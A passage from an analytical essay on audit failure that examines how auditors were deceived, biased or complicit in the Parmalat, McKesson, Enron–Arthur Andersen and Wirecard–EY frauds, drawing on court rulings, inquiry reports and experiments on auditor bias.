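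Deloitte was not simply a victim either. Two of its auditors accepted sentences under plea deals in the Milan case, so there was no full trial of what they knew. But the Corte di Cassazione credited Deloitte with noticing anomalies at Parmalat, and in autumn 2003 the firm declined to vouch for the value of a Cayman investment fund on Bonlat's books. By then it had approved the group's accounts for several years.

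Parmalat's fraud therefore involved both corruption and deception of auditors. Its managers had at least one corrupt auditor, who was useful partly because he could help them deceive another, Deloitte. He was more useful for this than a bribed bank clerk because he knew what an auditor would look for. The legally required change of auditors brought in a new firm that the fraudsters had to deceive, but their accomplice's firm continued to audit the subsidiary where they kept the false assets.

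### How to test an auditor's claim of deception

The main objection to this view is that much of the evidence for it comes from auditors defending themselves. An auditor who joined in the fraud or never checked for it would also claim to have been deceived. The claim is hard to disprove because either could point to a file full of forgeries. Even if the claim is true, it may be a poor excuse. In an opinion on one auditor's work, the SEC said that relying on management's assurances did not justify skipping meaningful checks.

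Forgeries are better evidence of an auditor's innocence if they were aimed at that auditor. Minkow's associates staged a building site for the partner in charge, which would have made little sense if he was in on the fraud. The McKesson confirmations are weaker evidence, because a corrupt partner might have wanted them in the file to satisfy junior staff or a reviewer.

An investigator can also compare the audit of the false items with the rest of the auditor's work. A corrupted auditor has a reason to be lax only where the fraud is. Price Waterhouse didn't write to customers in any department of McKesson, including those without fraud, which suggests habit more than an effort to protect the fraud. But it did make limited inspections of stock in other units, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out corruption.

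The auditor's response to bad news is often more revealing. Ernst & Whinney resigned and told the SEC about the allegation of a fake contract. Satyam's auditors did nothing about the contradictory bank replies, which is hard to explain if they were simply deceived.

Messages in which managers worry about what the auditor will find suggest that the auditor was deceived, while secret payments to the auditor, or shares the auditor holds in the client, may reveal a motive to collude. Insiders who confess can describe who attended which meeting, but they may exaggerate the auditor's role to get a lighter sentence, so their testimony needs support from documents.

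## The case that auditors overlook fraud without being recruited

A third view of audit failure is that many frauds survive because auditors want to keep a client happy, or repeat last year's routine, and so don't ask the question that would expose the fraud. When Coster asked his auditors not to write to McKesson's customers, they agreed, although a few honest replies could have ended the fraud. As far as anyone knows, nobody had bribed them to skip the check, and no forgery stopped them from making it.

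### How an honest auditor can come to favour a client

The best-known version of this view is "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits", a 2002 *Harvard Business Review* article by the decision researchers Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. They argued that unconscious bias is a bigger danger to audits than corruption. Bazerman and Loewenstein had taken the same position with another colleague in "The Impossibility of Auditor Independence", published in *MIT Sloan Management Review* in 1997, where they stressed that they weren't accusing auditors of corruption.

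Accounting rules leave plenty of room for bias. Suppose customers owe a company €500 million. The company expects 2 percent of this, or €10 million, never to be paid, while a disinterested accountant would expect 5 percent, or €25 million. The auditor only has to decide whether the company's figure is acceptable, not produce one. An auditor who would like to accept it will more easily think of reasons why the customers will pay. The auditor also knows the managers who would be upset by a refusal, but not the investors who might lose money.

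An auditor's small concessions can build up, because objecting to this year's estimate casts doubt on last year's approval. Bazerman and his co-authors thought an auditor in this position might begin to hide the errors knowingly, so that bias turns into corruption without anyone offering a bribe. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without noticing.

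Berry's *Unconscious Bias Not Corruption Causes Bad Audits* reports a simpler argument from Moore, that few accountants will give an unfavourable opinion on a company that pays them and can fire them. But this would apply equally to auditors who knew what they were doing, so the case for unconscious bias depends on experiments that can distinguish it from deliberate misreporting.

### Experiments on bias

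Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five hypothetical cases to 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. The auditors had five years' experience on average, and nine later withdrew their answers. Half read that the company in each case had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into the company. In one case, a company had paid $200 million for a football team that lost about $5 million a year, and had recorded $212 million of goodwill, an intangible asset. The auditors had to say whether they accepted the company's accounting and what they thought the right figures were.

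Auditors working for the company accepted its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). The difference is about 0.4 approvals per five cases, or 0.37 standard deviations. The auditors' own figures also favoured the company slightly more when they worked for it. The paper reports this second difference as not significant (p = 0.081), but the test statistic printed beside it would normally give a p-value of about 0.046, so either the reported p-value or the statistic is probably wrong.

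The participants had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed, and they signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Both facts probably made them stricter than usual. The experiment has no neutral group, so it can't show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's auditors were too harsh. It also can't show that the bias was unconscious, because an auditor could have favoured the client on purpose.

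The researchers addressed this last problem in two more experiments, each with 112 people who were mostly in their twenties and not professional auditors. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated over a fictional company. Afterwards, the agents privately estimated the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of professors. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents missed the bonus if they were too far off, so they presumably believed their estimates. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' value.

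The size of the bias did not depend significantly on whether agents received a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains or the chance of future business. In the other experiment, getting to know their clients made no significant difference to the agents' bias. But each experiment had only 56 agents, divided among three conditions, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Auditors are not supposed to take sides, but the agents had openly done so before giving their private estimates, and they may have wanted to appear consistent. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the experiments faced punishment for fraud.

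Other experiments suggest that the bias depends on the setting. Ronald King (2002) had people play managers and auditors in a game, and found that managers could win the auditors' trust with empty assurances. The bias disappeared when the auditors belonged to a group that pressured them to follow its norms. Kachelmeier and Van Landuyt (2017) found that a friendly relationship with the client made people playing auditors more lenient when an asset's value was uncertain, but not when it was clear. Neither experiment directly replicates the one with professional auditors.

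All this evidence concerns matters of judgement, such as the value of a football team. Bias might lead an auditor to accept an inflated figure for goodwill, but it is unlikely to make them misread €2 million in a bank letter as €300 million. In a fraud built on fictitious cash, bias would have to work earlier, by making the auditor feel no need to ask the bank.

### Choosing not to know

People also avoid information when they suspect they won't like it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had players choose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and leaving the stranger $5. About a quarter took the $6. Other players saw only their own payoffs but could click a button to see the stranger's for free. About 44 percent didn't click. When the stranger's payoffs were the same as in the first version, 63 percent took the $6. Vu and colleagues (2023) pooled experiments of this kind with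 more than 6,500 participants and found that about 40 percent avoided the free information.

These players knew there was something to find out, as did the audit partner in the earlier example who chose not to phone the bank. Unlike the partner, they had no professional duty to look and risked nothing by not looking.

Auditors also have more ordinary reasons to stop asking questions. The Journal of Accountancy cites a 2013 paper by Messier, Simon and Smith, which found that even experienced auditors often fail to seek further evidence when a client's explanation sounds plausible. Asking can also be unpleasant, and the DeGroote School of Business describes a study which found that clients' rudeness to auditors could reduce audit quality.

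### Coffee's gatekeepers

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, attributes the same behaviour to calculation. He calls auditors, securities analysts and some lawyers "gatekeepers" because they lend their reputations to companies that investors cannot check for themselves. In theory, an audit firm with thousands of clients should never risk its reputation to please one of them. In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee argues that going along with managers' misconduct became cheaper and more profitable for gatekeepers during the 1990s.

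Overlooking fraud became cheaper for auditors in the 1990s because investors lost some of their power to sue. In 1994, the US Supreme Court ruled that investors could not sue people who had merely aided a securities fraud. A law passed the next year made securities fraud lawsuits harder to start and limited most defendants to paying for their own share of the blame. Defendants who had knowingly broken the law could still have to pay for everyone's share, which gave auditors a financial reason not to find out whether a client was committing fraud.

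It became more profitable because audit firms sold more consulting. In 1990, the largest firms earned about $6 from accounting and auditing for every $1 of consulting they sold to their listed audit clients. By 1999, that had fallen to about $1.50. Consulting also gave clients a way to punish an auditor. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to announce it, which makes investors ask why, but it can cancel a consulting contract without telling anyone. In an interview with Multinational Monitor (2002), Coffee said that Enron had paid Andersen slightly more for consulting than for auditing in their last year together. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) describe a similar shift inside Andersen, where the group responsible for professional standards lost influence to the firm's salesmen.

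In the bribery example, an auditor who lied had a 10 percent chance of losing €30 million, an expected cost of €3 million. If a change in the law cuts the possible loss to €10 million, the expected cost falls to €1 million. An auditor who would lose €2 million of consulting profit by objecting is then €1 million better off staying silent, even if the client offers nothing.

Coffee's evidence is mostly about timing. American companies corrected their published earnings about 49 times a year from 1990 to 1997 and 156 times in 2000. But over the same period companies also paid executives more in stock options, which gave them a stronger motive to inflate profits whatever their auditors did. Studies of consulting fees have had mixed results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan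 and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail.

### Whether harsher penalties would help

If Coffee is right that auditors weigh the consequences of looking away, heavier penalties should make them look harder. Moore and colleagues expect penalties to have much less effect, because people cannot correct a bias they don't know they have. Punishment is also uncertain and years away, while a client's anger is immediate. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the SEC to remove the conflicts of interest instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions.

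In the experiments behind the unconscious-bias argument, agents on a fixed fee were about as biased as those with money at stake, so a fixed fee may not be enough if auditors still feel that they work for the client. The Gujarat auditors who reported less pollution at the plants that paid them seem to have done so out of calculation rather than a bias they couldn't control.

Both explanations can be true of the same audit firm. A partner may favour a client without realising it, while the firm's managers, worried about lawsuits, have someone unconnected to the audit review the file. Penalties could then improve the audit without making the partner more objective. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 drew on both ideas. It raised the penalties for fraud and banned audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

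### What a wilfully blind auditor costs the fraudster

Fraudsters don't have to recruit a wilfully blind auditor, and may even need one fewer accomplice as a result. In the bank example, the auditor accepted a scanned statement, so the finance director didn't have to bribe the clerk.

A fraudster can't count on auditors overlooking the fraud. A company can look for an accommodating audit firm, but it doesn't know whether next year's junior auditor will insist on phoning the bank. A cautious fraudster will pay the clerk anyway, so the audit still adds one helper to the fraud.

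A wilfully blind auditor may also turn on the client, because it can say that the client deceived it, whereas a corrupted auditor would have to confess to a crime. Once a journalist or regulator has made the suspicion public, staying silent is more dangerous for the auditor than resigning. According to Coffee's interview with Multinational Monitor, Andersen withdrew its certification of Enron's accounts about a month before the company failed. That was too late to help most investors. A usurper would likewise have little to fear from an auditor who speaks up only after the usurper has taken power.

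If the auditor instead covers up the fraud to protect themselves, the fraudster gains a recruit without the risk of approaching one.

### Whether looking away is complicity

Many people would say that an auditor who suspects fraud and avoids confirming it is complicit. If the auditor would have asked a less valuable client more questions, they have in effect sold their silence, even without an explicit deal.

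American criminal law often takes this view. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court applied the criminal-law rule that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to act deliberately to avoid learning of it. Courts then treat that person as if they knew. In *United States v. Natelli* (1975), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a partner at the accounting firm Peat Marwick. The trial judge had told jurors that they could infer knowledge if the partner had deliberately closed his eyes to the obvious.

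The rule does not cover unconsciously biased auditors, because they never believed that fraud was likely. It may also not cover auditors who had doubts but did nothing about them, since the Supreme Court required a deliberate step to avoid the truth. Moral judgement is less clear-cut and depends more on why the auditor didn't look. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) that wilful ignorance is sometimes, but not always, as blameworthy as knowledge. An auditor who avoids the truth to keep a fee seems worse than one who is exhausted and hopes for the best.

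Even if looking away is as bad as joining in, a fraud that relies on it is easier to organise, because the fraudster has nobody to persuade. The difficult case is a tacit understanding, in which the finance director can tell that the audit partner suspects something and both avoid the subject. If the partner would have resigned on being told everything, the director still had to hide the truth. If the partner would have signed anyway, the director already had a willing accomplice and avoided only the risk of asking.

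## What Arthur Andersen knew about Enron

Enron's managers hid parts of their fraud from Arthur Andersen but showed the firm other parts in detail. Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen had given it a clean opinion every year.

Unlike McKesson & Robbins and Parmalat, which invented assets, Enron mostly carried out real transactions and described them misleadingly, so that borrowed money looked like income from trading. The bankruptcy court appointed Neal Batson to investigate these deals. In *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (2003), he calculated that six accounting techniques produced 96 percent of the profit Enron reported for 2000 and allowed it to report debts of $10.2 billion instead of $22.1 billion.

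This makes it harder to say whether the auditor knew that the accounts were false. An auditor can know every term of a complicated deal and still believe that the rules allow the client's way of reporting it. That isn't possible when the client reports cash in a bank account that the auditor knows is empty.

### The 3 percent rule

A company must normally include in its accounts the debts and losses of any business it controls. Enron avoided this by using special-purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships created for a particular deal. American rules at the time let Enron leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled it, supplied at least 3 percent of the entity's capital, and was at risk of losing that money.

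An entity with $100 million of capital could borrow $97 million of it, even on Enron's guarantee, and keep the debt off Enron's balance sheet if an outside investor supplied the other $3 million. If that $3 million turned out to be safe from loss, all the debt had to go back into Enron's accounts.

### What Enron hid about Chewco

In 1997, Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, each owned half of an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron wanted to buy CalPERS out, but buying the stake itself would have required it to add JEDI's debts to its own. Its finance staff instead created an entity called Chewco to buy the stake for $383 million. Michael Kopper, who worked for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran Chewco.

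Three percent of $383 million is about $11.5 million, and Enron could not find an outside investor to supply it. According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), Chewco borrowed $11.4 million from Barclays Bank in a form that made the loans look like an investment. Kopper and a friend put in about $0.1 million. That would have just met the rule, but Chewco also set aside $6.6 million in cash as security for the bank. Barclays could not lose that part of its money, so the capital truly at risk was

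$11.4 million + $0.1 million − $6.6 million = $4.9 million

This is about 1.3 percent of $383 million, less than half of what the rule required.

A side agreement dated December 30, 1997 revealed the cash reserve. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that Enron had not given his firm this critical information. When Andersen saw the documents in late 2001, it concluded that Chewco had failed the test and warned Enron's directors of possible illegal acts. According to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, Enron then announced that it would add Chewco and JEDI to its accounts from 1997 onward. The change removed about $400 million of past profit, most of the $586 million Enron cut from its earlier results that November.

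Nobody has shown that Andersen knew about the reserve, but it had reviewed the deal in 1997 and could have asked Barclays whether any collateral protected the bank's money. An honest answer would have exposed the problem. A committee of Enron's board that investigated the deals said Andersen had declined to cooperate with its review, but Andersen (2002) disputed this.

### Fastow's secret guarantees

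In 1999, Enron's directors let Fastow, the company's finance chief, create and run two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron. He was supposed to get a good price for both Enron and the partnerships. Andersen knew about this conflict of interest. As far as the public evidence shows, it did not know that Enron had promised the partnerships they would not lose money on certain deals.

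Such a promise can turn a sale into a loan. If Enron sells part of a power plant for $11 million and secretly agrees to buy it back later at a profit to the buyer, the buyer no longer cares how the plant performs, and Enron has in effect borrowed $11 million. LJM1's purchase of a stake in Cuiabá, a Brazilian power project, followed this pattern. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the sale let Enron take the project off its balance sheet and record earnings. Enron bought the stake back in 2001 at a much higher price, even though the project had since suffered severe construction problems and cost overruns.

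Fastow and Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, kept a list of these promises, known as Global Galactic. The list became evidence at the 2006 trial of Enron's former leaders, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling. Fastow testified about it after pleading guilty in return for a lighter sentence, but the list supported his account. Causey had also pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

Batson found other side agreements that guaranteed investments in Enron's entities that were supposed to be at risk. Several Andersen accountants told his team that they had not known of the agreements and would have rejected the accounting if they had. He accepted that Enron's officers had deceived Andersen. But he thought a jury could find that the auditors had overlooked an obvious risk that such agreements existed and should have planned their audit to look for them.

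### What Andersen saw in the Raptors

In 2000, Enron created four entities called the Raptors, with LJM2 as the outside investor. They were supposed to protect Enron against falls in the value of its investments. In an ordinary hedge, somebody else agrees to pay if an investment loses value. But the Raptors had little to pay with except Enron shares that Enron had supplied. Vincent Kaminski, Enron's head of research, compared this to buying insurance for your house from your wife.

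Suppose one of Enron's investments lost $60 million. A Raptor would then owe Enron $60 million, and Enron would record a gain that cancelled the loss. But the Raptor could pay only out of shares that had come from Enron, so Enron was no better off. If Enron's share price fell as well, the Raptor could not pay even that way. Both the investments and the shares did lose value, and in early 2001 Enron added another 12 million shares, worth more than $600 million, to keep the Raptors going. When it closed them that autumn, it took a pre-tax loss of $710 million.

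The board committee found that Andersen had advised Enron on the Raptors from their creation to their end and had charged about $1.3 million for the work. Andersen therefore knew that Enron's own shares backed the hedges. In February 2000, John Stewart, a partner in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised on difficult accounting questions, wrote that he believed the entity was "nonsubstantive", but Andersen still approved the accounting.

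According to Batson, an Enron accountant apparently did conceal one important term from Andersen. Under a private understanding, the first Raptor would provide no hedges until LJM2, the outside investor, had received $41 million on its $30 million investment. After that, only Enron's shares would be left to support hedges on $734 million of investments. Concealing the term helped the Raptor appear to have an independent investor with money at risk. But even without knowing about it, Andersen could see that Enron was largely insuring itself.

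The Raptors also caused Enron to overstate its shareholders' equity (its assets minus its debts) by $1.2 billion. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the overstatement came from an accounting method that Andersen had advocated and later decided was wrong.

### Loans that Andersen let Enron report as cash from trading

Andersen also understood Enron's deals called prepays. Enron received cash in advance for a future delivery of gas or oil, but other contracts cancelled out the delivery, so Enron owed a fixed sum, as with a bank loan. Yet it reported the cash as coming from its normal operations, and the prepays supplied all $1.2 billion of the operating cash flow it reported for 1999.

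Before Enron published its accounts for 1999, and again for 2000, Andersen suggested that it disclose the effect of the prepays. According to Batson, another Andersen client had made such a disclosure, so the auditors knew what readers of the accounts would need. Enron's managers refused, and Andersen gave way and decided that the accounts were not misleading without the disclosure.

Shortly before the end of 1999, in a deal called Nahanni, Enron took out a loan in the form of US Treasury securities, sold them, and counted the proceeds as operating cash flow. It repaid the loan soon after the new year. Batson found that Andersen knew about the sale and the repayment and still allowed Enron to report the money this way.

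Andersen had been accommodating before. In its audit for 1997, it proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's reported profit of $105 million by $51 million, but it accepted Enron's decision to leave them out as immaterial. Berardino later defended this, saying that 1997 was an unusually poor year and that the auditors had compared the errors with Enron's normal profits.

### What Andersen's partners told the board

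David Duncan led Andersen's audit of Enron from 1997. In February 1999 he and three colleagues met the audit committee of Enron's board in London. They handed out a page that rated each of Enron's main accounting issues as high risk in at least one respect. On his copy of the talking points, Duncan had written that Andersen was "on board with all of these" but that many "push limits" and that others might take a different view.

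A lawyer for Thomas Bauer, another Andersen partner at the meeting, later confirmed that Duncan had told the committee this. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor, did not remember hearing that the practices pushed limits. He recalled that when the committee asked Andersen how it felt about the deals, Andersen usually said it was comfortable with them.

Andersen's partners were blunter with one another. In May 1999, Benjamin Neuhausen of the Professional Standards Group told Duncan that a partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer was a terrible idea and asked why any sane director would approve it. Duncan agreed, but he was willing to accept the arrangement if Enron's board approved it, which it did the following month.

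On February 5, 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest, the size of the LJM deals and Enron's dependence on such deals to meet its targets. According to an email about the meeting, some of Enron's earnings were "intelligent gambling", and Andersen's fees might one day reach $100 million a year. The partners decided to keep Enron. Their list of tasks included suggesting that a special committee of Enron's directors review whether the LJM deals were fair.

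A week later, Andersen met the audit committee again. Duncan's team had written in the slides for the partners' meeting that Enron's deals often required "extreme" judgement. The team changed the word to "significant" for the directors, though Duncan's notes suggest he may have said "extreme" aloud. Andersen had also calculated how much the deals added to Enron's income but did not give the directors those figures.

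The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded from meetings like these that Andersen had regularly told the directors about the risky accounting. Batson concluded that Andersen had failed to tell them what they needed to know. These findings are compatible because the directors heard that the accounting was risky, but not how much of Enron's profit depended on it or how worried some Andersen partners were.

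### The fees and the removal of Carl Bass

Enron reported paying Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Batson gives a lower total, $47.9 million, perhaps because he counted the payments differently. He says most of the money was for checking the accounts and internal controls and for advising on the special-purpose entities. If so, much of the "other" work was not ordinary management consulting. But Andersen was judging its own advice when it approved the accounting for an entity it had helped design.

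At least 86 accountants left Andersen for Enron between 1989 and 2000, and some reached senior posts in Enron's accounting and treasury departments. Enron was also Andersen's largest client. These ties fit John Coffee's view that auditors gained more by pleasing clients than by protecting their reputation.

Carl Bass, another member of the Professional Standards Group, objected to several of the LJM and Raptor deals. Duncan's team went ahead despite his advice and wrote in some of its memos that he had agreed when he had not. Causey complained about Bass, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from work on Enron.

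An audit firm can overrule one of its experts in good faith, because accountants disagree about difficult rules. The memos are harder to explain innocently, because they would have led someone reviewing the file later to believe that Andersen's specialists supported the accounting. The team may have misunderstood Bass, but if it misreported his advice on purpose, it was already protecting itself and Enron from scrutiny.

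### What three inquiries found

A committee of Enron's board, usually known as the Powers committee after its chairman William Powers, reported in February 2002 (reprinted in U.S. House of Representatives, 2002). It concluded that the evidence suggested Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities" in its audits, or meet its obligation to tell the board about concerns over Enron's controls on deals with related parties, such as Fastow's partnerships. The committee did not say that Andersen had joined a fraud.

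The Senate subcommittee's formal findings, in July 2002, were about Enron's directors. The subcommittee found that they had failed to ensure the auditor's independence, because they let Andersen do internal auditing and consulting while it was also Enron's outside auditor. It also found that the board had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting "with Andersen's concurrence". That wording means Andersen agreed to the accounting, but it doesn't establish whether Andersen thought the accounts were false.

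Batson went furthest, finding "sufficient evidence from which a fact-finder could conclude" that Andersen had committed professional negligence and that it had "aided and abetted" certain Enron officers in breaching their fiduciary duties (their duties to act honestly and loyally towards the company). The officers had breached these duties by using the special-purpose entities to produce misleading accounts.

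To prove that Andersen aided and abetted Enron's officers, a claimant would have to show that it actually knew of their wrongdoing and gave them substantial help, and that harm to Enron was a direct or foreseeable result. According to Batson, it would generally not be enough to show that Andersen suspected the wrongdoing or should have known of it. He thought a jury could infer actual knowledge from the help Andersen gave and from its clear understanding of how the deals affected Enron's accounts.

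This is the most serious finding about what Andersen knew, but Batson was deciding only whether a claim was strong enough to put before a jury. He accepted that jurors might draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Andersen could also argue that Enron was more to blame because Enron's officers had organised the deception.

### The shredding and the court cases

Andersen's destruction of documents, the best-known part of the story, happened after the fraud had begun to come to light. On October 19, 2001, Enron told Andersen that the SEC had begun an inquiry. Four days later, Duncan told his team to follow the firm's document retention policy, which required staff to discard drafts and other papers they did not need. The team shredded large quantities of paper and deleted emails until early November, when the SEC sent Andersen a subpoena.

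The shredding suggests that people at Andersen feared what an investigator would read. They might have been hiding evidence of fraud, but merely careless auditors would also have had something to hide. The shredding is therefore weak evidence of what they believed when they signed the accounts, and it could not have helped Enron pass its earlier audits.

Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice, not accounting fraud. In June 2002, a jury in Houston found it guilty of corruptly persuading its staff to withhold or destroy documents. Some jurors said afterwards that they had relied on an email rather than on the shredding. In the email, an Andersen lawyer, Nancy Temple, advised David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, to change a memo about one of Enron's press releases. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies that August, and thousands of its employees lost their jobs.

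The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in May 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions. They allowed jurors to convict Andersen even if it honestly believed its conduct was lawful, although the law required it to have known it was doing wrong. They also didn't require jurors to find that Andersen had a particular official proceeding in mind when it destroyed documents. The court did not decide whether Andersen was innocent, and it had no reason to consider the quality of the audits. Prosecutors did not retry the firm.

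Duncan had pleaded guilty to obstruction in April 2002 and testified against the firm. After the Supreme Court's ruling, a judge let him withdraw his plea. In 2008, he settled a civil case in which the SEC alleged that he had been reckless in not knowing that his clean opinions were false. The SEC did not accuse him of knowing that the accounts were false, though recklessness may have been easier to prove. He neither admitted nor denied the allegation, and he accepted a ban on practising before the SEC. Three other former partners, including Bauer, accepted suspensions over improper professional conduct.

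### The case for Andersen

Andersen's defenders say that people condemned the firm before they knew the facts. The accountant Mary Ashby Morrison (2004) argues in *Rush to judgment* that the destruction of the firm and the new rules for accountants rested on a theory "unsupported by facts". In *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, Andrews (2002), the firm's global managing partner, dismissed the Powers report as a self-review that protected Enron's leaders and directors. He blamed Enron's collapse on their poor business decisions.

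Considerable evidence supports this defence. Enron lied to Andersen about Chewco, the LJM guarantees and the first Raptor. Berardino said that Enron had withheld information about Chewco, but he admitted that Andersen had made a mistake of judgement about a smaller entity connected with LJM1. Chewco accounted for about 80 percent of the profit that the two entities wrongly added to Enron's accounts. The 3 percent rule encouraged companies to use entities funded almost entirely by debt. Enron's lawyers, banks and directors also had chances to object. No court convicted anybody at Andersen of helping with the accounting fraud.

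The defence is weaker for the deals that Andersen understood. Batson concluded that the accounting for many of them broke the rules. Even where the accounting followed the rules, the accounts had to give a fair picture overall. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), an American appeals court ruled that compliance with accounting rules was evidence, but not conclusive proof, of an auditor's good faith. Andersen told Enron's directors that the accounting was risky, but that didn't correct the figures that investors read.

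### Which deals needed Andersen's knowledge?

Enron's accounting for Chewco depended on Andersen not knowing about the $6.6 million reserve. An auditor who knew about it could not have argued that 1.3 percent was enough, and would have had to reject the accounting or join the fraud. Enron avoided that problem by withholding one agreement from Andersen. Only the few people at Enron, Chewco and Barclays who had arranged the reserve had to know about it, and not all of them had to know that Enron would mislead its auditor.

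The same was true of the LJM guarantees. If Andersen had known that LJM1 was guaranteed against losing money on Cuiabá, it would have had to treat the sale as a loan or knowingly approve false accounts. Fastow controlled the buyer, so he and Causey could agree to the guarantee without telling Andersen, although Andersen had made this easier by tolerating Fastow's two roles.

Enron hid LJM2's early return from Andersen, but it could not have recorded the gains from the Raptors if Andersen had refused to let Enron's own shares support the hedges. Andersen knew enough to refuse, and specialists at the firm had already objected. On this evidence, Duncan's team was at least wilfully blind. The team would count as corrupted if it knew that the hedges made Enron's profits false, but whether it knew this remains disputed.

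Andersen understood that the money from the prepays and Nahanni was borrowed, so Enron needed the auditors to accept a misleading description of it. If they realised that readers of the accounts would be misled, Enron had in effect recruited them into the fraud. But Enron only had to persuade them that the rules could be read in its favour, not ask them to join a crime. This was much safer than offering a bribe, because an auditor who refused could have objected to the accounting without discovering that a fraud was under way.

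If its auditor had insisted on reporting these loans as loans, Enron would have lost all of its reported operating cash flow for 1999. Enron might have looked for another firm, but it would have had to persuade that firm to accept the same accounting. The fraud as Enron ran it therefore depended on Andersen's tolerance, although some of its most important deals worked only because Enron hid facts about them from Andersen.

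## What EY knew about Wirecard

Wirecard's auditor, EY, had to establish whether the company really had the €1.9 billion in cash it reported. That was a simpler question than the one Enron's auditors argued about, which was how to describe real deals.

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments for shops and websites. EY became its auditor in 2009. In September 2018, Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. On June 22, 2020, it admitted that the €1.9 billion very probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency.

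### The business in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines

Wirecard had real customers in Europe but lacked licences to process payments in some other countries. It said it passed customers there to local partner firms for a commission. The three main partners were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report* reports that, on paper, this business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit.

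If a partner handled €100 million of card payments, charged the shops 3 percent and owed Wirecard two-thirds of the fee, Wirecard would record €2 million of revenue. The partner supposedly sent that money to a trustee instead of to Wirecard. The trustee, an outside firm, was said to hold it in a bank account as security in case the shops failed and their customers demanded refunds.

The money supposedly went to a trustee rather than into Wirecard's own bank account, where an auditor could have checked it against the bank's records. Wirecard could therefore report large profits for years without receiving any cash from them, and nobody had to move real money in a circle, as the brothers at McKesson & Robbins had done.

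Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, later concluded that the partner business had probably never existed. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's operations in Dubai, has confessed to most of the prosecutors' allegations. dpa-AFX's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht*, a German news agency report from the criminal trial, quotes him calling the company's figures "synthetic fictions".

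### From the trustee's letter to EY's opinion

At the end of 2018, Wirecard claimed to have a large sum in Singapore. The supposed trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services, a small local firm, and the supposed bank was OCBC, one of the largest in the country.

The partner firms confirmed to EY how much business they had done with Wirecard, and the trustee confirmed how much money it held. EY therefore had letters from two apparently separate outside sources supporting the figures in Wirecard's ledger. On April 24, 2019, EY gave Wirecard a clean opinion for 2018, the fifth in a row for the years that later came before the courts.

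EY had not obtained the balance from the bank, OCBC. Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, cites a Financial Times report that from 2016 to 2018 the auditors relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had such an account there. An honest reply from OCBC to one letter could have exposed the fraud, and the fraudsters apparently did not need to bribe anyone at the bank.

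Christian Orth, the partner responsible for professional practice at EY Germany, defended this when he testified to a German parliamentary committee in 2021. Accounting Today's *Wirecard 'criminals' duped us, says EY auditor* reports that he confirmed EY had not asked for bank statements for the trustee accounts for years, but said relying on the trustee complied with auditing rules. German accounting scholars had disagreed in 2020 about whether the rules allowed this. Even if they did, a trustee's letter is weaker evidence than a letter from the bank that keeps the account. The trustee only reports what the bank has told it, and Wirecard was the trustee's client.

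Brian Fox, a former auditor who founded a company that sells electronic bank confirmations, told Kahn that auditors often make such mistakes. He said they rarely check whether the person who answers has the authority to, and that as an auditor he had never checked a bank's address. Fox has a product to sell, but OCBC's denial supports his point. He also noted that the banks Wirecard named were outside his company's network, and that some fraudsters choose banks for that reason.

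### Who supplied the false evidence

Citadelle's director, R. Shanmugaratnam, signed letters falsely stating that the firm held money for Wirecard. A Singapore court convicted him of falsifying documents and James Henry O'Sullivan, a British businessman, of abetting him. In 2025 it sentenced Shanmugaratnam to ten years in prison and O'Sullivan to six and a half. Two former employees of Wirecard in Singapore had gone to prison in 2023 for taking money from the company, not for deceiving its auditor.

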